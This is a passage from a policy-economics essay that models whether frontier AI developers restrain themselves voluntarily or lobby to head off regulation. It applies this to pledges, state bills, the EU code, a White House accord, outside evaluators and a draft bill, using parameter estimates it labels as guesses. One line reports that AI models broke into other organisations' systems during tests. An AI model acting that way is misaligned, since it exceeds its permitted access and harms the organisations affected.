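k/M is the organising cost as a share of what the full law would be worth to campaigners, and ρ is the chance that the law passes after any lobbying. The last term, b/(cM²), is the blocking cost as a share of what the full law would cost the industry, and it drops out if the industry doesn't lobby. No campaign starts if k/M is at least ρ.

### What a campaign costs

Campaigners for AI laws are already spending money, so there is no general blockade. Much of the visible spending on their side comes from Public First, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can spend without limit on elections). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million backing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York congressional primary. A serious national campaign therefore seems to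 cost tens of millions of dollars, and a campaign in one state presumably costs less.

The value of a law to the people who pay for the campaign is harder to estimate, so the ranges for k/M given here are guesses. Someone who thinks a strict law would remove even a small chance of catastrophe might value it at billions of dollars. If a campaign costs $50 million and the law is worth $1 billion to $10 billion to its backers, k/M is between 0.005 and 0.05. A law that only requires disclosure or audits is worth less to them, but they still need staff and lawyers to campaign for it, so k/M might be between 0.02 and 0.2.

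Anthropic, the developer of Claude and one of the regulated companies, is paying part of the cost of organising for regulation. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) puts its gifts to Public First Action at $40 million. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the network's non-profit must not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In the preemption models, no firm pays its opponents' organising costs. If Anthropic keeps funding the campaign, its rivals may not be able to end it by restraining themselves enough to satisfy the public.

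Public opinion should also make organising easier, but the figures are mostly about data centres. Fortune (2026) cites a Pew survey from March in which about a third of Americans thought data centres were, on balance, bad for the environment, energy prices and life nearby. In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. A voter who fears a higher electricity bill may not care whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, so these figures are weak evidence about k for a safety law.

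A widely reported accident should lower k/M both by informing people at no cost to campaigners, as the Toxic Release Inventory did, and by making a law seem more valuable. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI.

### How likely a law is to pass

Most state AI bills fail. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, counts 1,208 state bills in 2025, of which 144 (12 per cent) became law. In 2024, 99 of 634 (16 per cent) became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) uses a narrower count of 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. State legislatures passed 20 of these, a little under 10 per cent.

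These rates are a poor guide to the threat that frontier developers face. Only 2.9 per cent of the bills the Forum classified were about frontier or foundation models, and another 5.4 per cent were about AI safety. The rate for a single bill also understates the chance that at least one will pass. If an industry faced 20 bills, each with an independent 9.5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 86 per cent of the time. Real bills are not independent, because legislators copy each other and often face the same opponents. But a company that sells in every state has to worry about the most active state rather than the average one.

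Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of certain large frontier developers, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's governor has signed bills on independent audits. The chance of a similar law in another large state might be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. Governors can still veto such bills, as California's did with the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024.

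POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, but the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes that Congress has not acted on comprehensive AI legislation. A 5 to 40 per cent probability of a strict federal law within the next few years, before lobbying, seems reasonable, though confidence in this range is low.

State laws also face federal attempts to override them. (American lawyers call this preemption, which is unrelated to preemption by firms.) The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but Tech Policy Press (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge them. The order also directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

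The possibility of a federal override can change what firms do even if the override never happens. Suppose a state audit law has a 90 per cent chance of passing and k/M is 0.1. Preemption would cost the industry 79 per cent of what the law would cost it, and waiting would cost 90 per cent on average, so the industry preempts. If the law has only a three in four chance of surviving a federal challenge, the chance that it passes and survives is about 68 per cent, and so is the average cost of waiting. Preemption would cost 73 per cent, so the industry waits.

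Developers can no longer prevent an AI law in the European Union. AI Law Tracker lists the EU's AI Act as in effect, with its main obligations applying from August 2026. A developer that sells in Europe has to meet those obligations there and may find it cheap to do the same elsewhere. An American observer could then mistake compliance with European law for voluntary effort.

### How strict the law might be

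The mildest proposals require developers to disclose their safety practices. Audits are more demanding, and a draft federal bill of June 2026 would have required them twice a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would go much further by giving the government power to block models. If that power counts as 1, disclosure might be 0.1 and audits 0.3, though the spacing between these values is a guess and only their order is clear.

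The government can also impose severe restrictions without a new law. Axios's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, after which its models went offline, and that OpenAI faced government delays in releasing its latest model. Officials who can act this way don't need campaigners to organise or legislators to vote. Developers would have to satisfy those officials, as in Glachant's models, where the regulator takes the initiative.

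### What it costs to block a law

Lobbying by the specialist AI companies is growing quickly from a low base. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For the same quarter, Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, lists $1.3 million for the chip maker Nvidia and $7.1 million for Meta. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them, nearly double their first-quarter total. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

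The economy as a whole spends much more on AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure includes work on copyright, defence contracts and data centres, so it overstates spending against safety laws.

Election spending has recently exceeded the developers' own lobbying. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Stan reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

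These sums are tiny for the companies involved, since $100 million is 0.02 per cent of the value of a company worth $500 billion. But the amount spent doesn't show whether the money made a law less likely. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

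By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The networks may have learned that open industry support hurts a candidate. The lack of a strict federal law doesn't show that lobbying works, because most bills fail without anyone paying to stop them.

Whether a blocking campaign is worthwhile also depends on what the law would cost the industry. Suppose the campaign takes $100 million, the size of Leading the Future's original fund. If a law requiring audits would cost the whole industry $50 million, b/(cM²) is 2, and blocking the law would cost more than complying. If a law creating a power to block models would cost the industry $1 billion to $20 billion, the ratio is between 0.1 and 0.005, and the same campaign would cost much less than complying, provided that it works.

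### What restraint costs in a race

The cost of effort includes staff, audits, computing power for safety work, and any delay in releasing models. Delay is probably the largest part of that cost when measures are strict. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives a simple way to model delay, with two developers sharing a market in proportion to how fast each works.

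If one developer slows down by a tenth and its rival doesn't, its market share falls from 50 to about 47 per cent, so it loses about 5 per cent of its sales. It loses 20 per cent if it slows by a third and 33 per cent if it slows by half. A developer that moved a tenth of its computing power to safety work would therefore lose about 5 per cent if its speed fell in proportion.

The costs of a race rise less steeply than the squared costs in the earlier calculations, which makes preemption less attractive. Suppose a law would halve the developer's speed and k/M is 0.05. With squared costs and no lobbying, the industry makes no effort when the chance of the law is between about 7 and 89 per cent. With the costs of a race, that range widens to between about 5 and 93 per cent, and the small early effort that Lyon and Maxwell predict for an unlikely law almost disappears.

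### Acting together and being believed

Frontier developers should find it easier to preempt a law because there are so few of them. The June draft would have required audits of four, and adding Meta and Microsoft makes six. In a group this small, one company's refusal could be enough to start a campaign, so each has less reason to free-ride.

Antitrust law makes it harder to use this advantage. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

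AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance on what companies may do together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

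The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method for testing models resembles the agreements to cut pollution that Maxwell and colleagues thought lawful. An agreement to delay releasing models resembles a limit on output, so the companies are least free to coordinate on delay, which is probably the kind of restraint that costs them most.

Campaigners must also be able to see the effort. American factories had to report their toxic releases, but outsiders know much less about safety work inside AI companies. Audits would help, but audits required by a law would come too late to help firms preempt that law.

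If k/M is 0.1 and the chance of a law is 90 per cent, the industry can preempt the law only if campaigners credit it with effort equal to 89 per cent of the standard. If they credit only half of what it does, the industry would have to do 178 per cent of what the law would require, and it would be better off with the law.

A voluntary agreement with a regulator avoids some of these problems, but developers have to be patient enough to keep it. Suppose a developer discounts future profits at 30 to 100 per cent a year because it expects the technology to change quickly (these rates are guesses too). If a law would take two years to follow a broken agreement, the developer's discount factor over that delay is about 0.25 to 0.6. In the version of Glachant's model with squared costs, a developer will keep an agreement stricter than the law only if this factor is larger than the weight that legislators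 put on welfare. If Altman is right that AI money has little influence, that weight may be high, in which case few such agreements would last.

### What the ranges imply

| Quantity | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| k/M for a strict federal law | 0.005 to 0.05 | low |
| k/M for disclosure or audits | 0.02 to 0.2 | low |
| Chance of an audit law in another large state | 0.5 to 0.9 | medium |
| Chance of a strict federal law in the next few years, before lobbying | 0.05 to 0.4 | low |
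| M for disclosure, audits and a power to block models | 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | high for the order, low for the spacing |
| b/(cM²) for audits | above 1 | medium |
| b/(cM²) for a strict federal law | 0.005 to 0.1 | low |
| Discount factor over two years | 0.25 to 0.6 | low |
| Number of leading American developers | 4 to 6 | high |

The next table applies the formula to values from these ranges and to one case outside them, in which a strict federal law is nearly certain. The calculations again assume squared costs and treat the developers as a single industry whose effort campaigners can see. The two cost columns show costs as shares of what the full law would cost the industry.

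| Situation | k/M | Chance of passage after any lobbying | Cost of preempting | Expected cost of not preempting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit law, very likely | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | the industry preempts with 89 per cent of the standard |
| Audit law, likely | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | the industry waits |
| Strict federal law, lobbying cuts the chance from 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.17 | the industry lobbies |
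| Strict federal law, lobbying cuts the chance to 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | the industry preempts with 17 per cent of the standard |
| Strict federal law, lobbying would cut the chance to 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | no campaign | no effort and no lobbying |
| Strict federal law, nearly certain | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | the industry waits for the law |

(In the rows where the industry lobbies or could lobby, b/(cM²) is 0.02. In the others, lobbying isn't worth its cost.)

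Audit laws are close to the boundary between preemption and waiting, so small changes in the estimates reverse the result. When developers preempt an audit law, they do nearly everything it would have required. Their practices would be similar whether they preempted the law or waited, so it is hard to tell from those practices which they did.

For a strict federal law, most of the range leads to lobbying. With k/M at 0.01, the industry prefers fighting the law to preempting it if the chance of passage after lobbying is between about 1 and 96 per cent. Raising k/M to 0.05 narrows that range to about 7 to 87 per cent. Raising the blocking cost from 2 to 10 per cent of what the law would cost doesn't change the outcome in the third row.

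The answer for a strict law therefore depends most on the chance that it passes after lobbying, which is also the number with the least evidence, because nobody knows how much the industry's spending lowers it. If lobbying hardly works, developers should still wait unless the law is nearly certain. If lobbying works extremely well, campaigners may stop campaigning for the law. Between these extremes, the model predicts conflict and almost no preemptive effort, so other motives would have to explain most of the costly safety work that developers do while a strict federal law is possible but uncertain.

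The estimates also allow a bargain. In the third row, a fight costs the industry 17 per cent of what the law would cost it, so it would accept a binding agreement of up to 41 per cent of the standard. Campaigners expect to gain only 14 per cent from a fight after their expenses. Both sides would therefore prefer an agreement between 14 and 41 per cent of the standard to a fight, if somebody could promise that no stricter law would follow.

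A federal override of state laws comes closest to such a promise. The June draft combined the audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes the draft to a Republican and a Democrat. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Roll Call quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. These opponents may have thought the audits were too little to ask in return for the freeze. The promise would also have lasted only three years and couldn't have bound a later Congress.

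### Rivals abroad

The pollution models have no race in them. The 2020 model does, and its payoffs show why a developer might prefer a law to voluntary restraint. Suppose a market is worth 4 in each round, safe work costs a developer 1, and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. Leaving aside the prize for winning the race and the risk of an accident, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
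|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Suppose the first developer stands for American companies and its rival for foreign ones. If both start out unsafe, the American companies lose 1 under a law that makes both safe, but 1.4 if they alone restrain themselves, because they also lose customers. Lyon's argument that voluntary restraint may be cheaper than a law fails here, since the law slows the foreign companies too.

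This can rule out preemption altogether. Suppose voluntary restraint always costs 40 per cent more than restraint that a law imposes on everyone, and k/M is 0.05. Even if the law is certain to pass, preemption costs 1.26 times as much as the law would, so the American companies would prefer the law.

If the law can't reach foreign developers, restraint costs the American side 1.4 whether it is voluntary or required by law. The ordinary conditions for preemption then apply again, but the law costs more than it would if it bound everybody, so a given lobbying budget is smaller relative to that cost. The same American company could reasonably support an international rule and lobby against a national one.

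### Harm that nobody can undo

In the preemption models, a guarantee of half the restraint is as good for the public as a 50% chance of full restraint. Lyon also says that activists can return later if firms do too little. Neither point holds if the harm is an irreversible catastrophe.

Suppose unrestrained development carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and campaigners need five years to win a law. The chance of a catastrophe before the law arrives is about 10 per cent. If firms voluntarily halved the yearly risk from the start, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Campaigners therefore have a reason to accept early restraint even if it delays the law somewhat, but they also have a reason to reject it if it would end the campaign and leave a 1 per cent risk every year from then on.

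A company can't weigh these outcomes as the public would, because it can lose no more than its own value. A catastrophe that costs society a hundred times the company's value looks the same to its shareholders as one that costs exactly that value. Its managers, however, may care about the harm itself.

### Developers with different aims

The pollution models assume that firms care only about profit. Suppose instead that a developer values each unit of its own restraint at 0.4, and restraint of V costs it V². It will choose restraint of 0.2 even without the threat of a law. If a law then becomes more likely and the developer doesn't change its behavior, an observer who looks only at the level of restraint will wrongly attribute it to the threat.

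Treating the industry's political spending as one sum is also misleading, because it serves different aims. Anthropic supports a network that wants stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's president supports one that wants lighter rules. This split could reflect different convictions, but it also fits the theory that firms use rules to burden their rivals. The researcher James Andrew Lewis, whom Earle quotes, takes the second view: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Spending figures can't show which explanation is right, since a company could spend the same amount for either reason.

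### Pledges in a development race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) builds on the same kind of race. Developers can act independently or sign a binding commitment to work safely, with penalties only for those who sign and then break it. The paper finds that these commitments produce socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario it considers, while penalizing all risk-taking can do harm.

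To illustrate this with the payoffs above, suppose unsafe work also causes accidents that reduce the developer's own payoff by an average of 1.2 per round. Two unsafe developers now earn 0.8 each, less than the 1 each would earn if both were safe. But each still gains 0.2 by being unsafe, whatever the other does. If both sign a pledge with a penalty of more than 0.2 for breaking it, both have a reason to keep it.

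If accidents reduce a developer's payoff by only 0.5, two unsafe developers get 1.5 each. A penalty that forced both to be safe would reduce this to 1. The commitments avoid this kind of over-regulation because neither developer would sign a pledge.

But the example includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If their accidents also reduced outsiders' payoffs by 3 in each round, society would be better off if both developers were safe, but a voluntary pledge would not help achieve this. Voluntary commitments work when developers want to be safe but can't trust each other, but not when they would rather let others bear the risk.

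In the 2021 paper, either an institution or other developers can impose penalties. Competitors who punished each other for moving too fast would invite the kind of antitrust suit that AI companies already face, so an institution would probably have to impose the penalties. The model is also coarse, as *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges, because a developer can only be safe or unsafe. It therefore can't show how much effort is just enough to head off a law.

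### Rules for the wrong company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain instead of a race. One company creates a general-purpose model, and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can add safety at a cost that rises with the square of the amount it adds. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

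In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the creator brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns about 0.19.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the creator, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The creator can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to meet the standard anyway. The final product is slightly less safe than it was without regulation. The creator's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls almost to zero. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a minimum near 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter.

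Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies in this simple game share the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist backfires. The result would matter less if customers or courts held the creator responsible for unsafe products, a possibility the game leaves out.

Regulating both companies can instead help everyone. If the creator has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't reach this result by themselves, because once the creator invested, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason firms openly call for regulation.

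There seems to be no formal model in which AI developers choose between safety work and lobbying. Laufer and colleagues take the rule as given. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) solves a related game, in which a more open AI model is cheaper for another company to improve, but it also leaves out lobbying.

If firms in the supply-chain model could lobby, a developer could try to change a proposed rule instead of blocking it, an option that the pollution models lack. In the example, the creator gains from a weak rule that binds only the specialist, so it would lobby for such a rule. A developer could therefore publicly support an AI safety law that leaves the final product less safe than it would be with no law.

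## What frontier AI companies did under threat of regulation, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, frontier AI developers both regulated themselves and lobbied, which are alternatives in the models. They signed several sets of voluntary safety commitments and lobbied over bills that would have made similar commitments compulsory. Their conduct is most informative when a legislator proposes to turn a voluntary practice into law. A company that restrained itself to prevent a law should oppose the proposal or try to weaken it, whereas one that wants to burden its rivals should support it. So should a company that wants to be careful but fears losing customers to less careful rivals.

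### Pledges in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Congress was not close to passing a law at the time, but the White House had announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. Eight more companies made the commitments that September, and Apple did the following July.

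In Lyon and Maxwell's game, firms make only a small effort to regulate themselves when a law is unlikely, and these promises were small. Nobody could fine a company for breaking them, and the wording let companies judge how much was enough. If the companies meant to prevent regulation, they only partly succeeded. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress passed no comprehensive law, but it might well not have passed one even without the promises. The promises were also to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force, which is an odd term if the companies meant to prevent regulation.

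In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only 52 per cent overall and 17 per cent on the security of model weights. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, so the scores measure disclosure better than restraint. Disclosure still matters a great deal for preemption, because campaigners have to see companies' efforts. Finding out what companies had done took effort. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask what progress they had made.

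We would expect this spread of scores if some companies were free-riding. But some companies had signed more than a year after others, and small developers may have had less to disclose, which could also explain the spread.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies went further and promised to publish frameworks describing what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Most of the leading American developers had published a framework, at least in draft, by the deadline of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before they signed, so for them the pledge mostly confirmed existing practice.

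The threat of regulation doesn't explain the Seoul promises well. European governments gave final approval to the EU's AI Act on the same day, so the promises came too late to prevent it. The United States still had no binding rules to make companies follow through, as Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* points out. Companies also had other reasons to sign, since a host government was asking and a refusal would have been conspicuous.

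### Two bills in California

California provides the best comparison, because its legislature passed a strict bill and then a milder one. The strict bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

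Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

| Company | SB 1047 (stricter, 2024) | SB 53 (milder, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | won amendments, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed |
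| OpenAI | opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | asked the governor to accept participation in federal or European schemes as compliance |
| Meta | opposed it | called it a positive step after the governor had signed |

The extended game, in which firms can lobby, predicts roughly this pattern. On the rough scale used earlier, disclosure counts as 0.1 and audits as 0.3. The cost of compliance is the square of these values, so a disclosure law would cost firms 0.01 and an audit law 0.09. A lobbying campaign that costs 0.02 is more expensive than obeying the disclosure law but less than a quarter as expensive as obeying the audit law, so companies would fight the audit bill and accept the disclosure bill.

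The voluntary pledges did not stop either bill from reaching the governor, and they seem to have supplied the content of the second. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies although no federal law required it. He was arguing for a national transparency standard and against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Companies that already published such policies had little more to do when California required them. This fits Denicolò's model, in which early effort shows a government that complying with a rule would cost little, better than it fits preemption.

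OpenAI's conduct comes closer to preemption. On 21 August 2024 it opposed SB 1047 in a letter, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. Eight days later the federal AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to give it access to new models before release. In 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. This is nearly a textbook request for a voluntary agreement in place of a law, although OpenAI's stated reason, that 50 different sets of state rules would be hard to follow, is also reasonable.

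Anthropic signed the same kind of federal agreement but did not oppose the bill. It endorsed SB 53, arguing that without a common rule, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company with that worry would support the law whether or not it wanted to hurt its rivals.

### A European code for an existing law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while a company that refuses to sign has to prove its compliance by other means. The code only resembles self-regulation, because the Act already bound companies whether or not they signed.

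Companies therefore could not preempt regulation, and the models predict only that a company will pick the cheapest way to comply and lobby over whatever is still undecided. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

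The French developer Mistral both lobbied and regulated itself within about a week. Its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to important parts of the Act, and then the company said it would sign the code. A delay would have saved Mistral money, and signing would save it money if the Commission refused the delay. American manufacturers had a similar reason to join the 33/50 programme, since members seem to have had fewer inspections.

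Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. Meta may have expected higher costs than its rivals because it had released the weights of its main models for anybody to download, which makes some duties harder to meet. It may also have been more willing to test the law in court. A single refusal isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

The threat of regulation grew quickly in 2026. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI. The sponsors of the federal draft that combined audits with a freeze on state laws introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. But the Trump administration opposed new safety rules, so a federal law remained unlikely in the short run.

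The developers at first disagreed about who should act. In early June OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day later Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and promised to study how to do so. The following week Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

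In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws because few policymakers had been willing to consider anything stronger and nobody knew what form the risks would take. If that is right, Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence that it didn't want a stronger law.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They argued that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

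The letter's signatories offered no restraint and opposed no bill, so it fits neither preemption nor lobbying against a law. They described the situation in the 2021 paper on voluntary commitments, where developers would rather all be safe but can't trust each other. Signing required little of them, though, and a request for tools is much weaker than a request for a law.

On 12 September Amodei published a plan for slowing development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. The investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to discipline them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

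With the race payoffs given earlier, a developer gains 1.4 per round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so telling each one to slow down by itself would fail. But if a developer had to pay damages averaging more than 1.4 per round for unsafe work, it would choose to be safe without any approval system. That is a serious argument for liability, though it is weakest for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

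Seventeen days later the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment
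- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding.

Segerson and Miceli's model explains the accord's weakness fairly well. A regulator with a weak threat gets a weak agreement, and this regulator didn't want a law. The closest historical parallel is the Clinton administration's 1993 climate plan, which offered voluntary programmes after the energy tax failed. But the accord doesn't promise firms that no law will follow, which is what makes an agreement valuable to them in these models. Its text allows for the measures to become law later, and no president could have bound Congress or the states anyway.

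The White House and the signatories interpreted the accord differently. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". A company could therefore sign either to prevent a law or to prepare for one.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies joined six governments in a similar promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not join. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google had signed the accord in September, so it doesn't reject voluntary commitments in general.

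### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went beyond the accord on one point. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It said it did this because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but an outside team could see the evidence and publish conclusions. In November OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations, including METR.

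Embedded evaluators could make more of a company's safety work visible, but the first results, from 5 November, suggest they do so only partly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company that completely controlled its evaluator would probably not have allowed the second finding.

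On the same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that campaigners have to take METR's word for much of the case.

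Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them are socially close to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. The last point matters most for the formal models, in which only binding effort can preempt a law. However, shutting out its evaluators would attract attention, which gives a company some reason to keep the arrangement.

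### A bill that Anthropic wrote

On 16 October Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess developers. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of their assessment.

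Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and finds it much weaker in several respects:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act has standards and licences for them.
- Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators.
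- Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions on security, on models that escape their developer's control and on automated AI research.

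Of these episodes, this one best fits the models in which a firm works to weaken a law. Glachant's firm pays to lower the standard, and Anthropic's draft set a lower standard than the main bill in Congress. The draft also resembles the bargain described earlier, in which developers accept some restraint in return for a promise that nothing stricter will follow. Critics complained that the bill was rigid, but its rigidity would make that promise valuable to developers.

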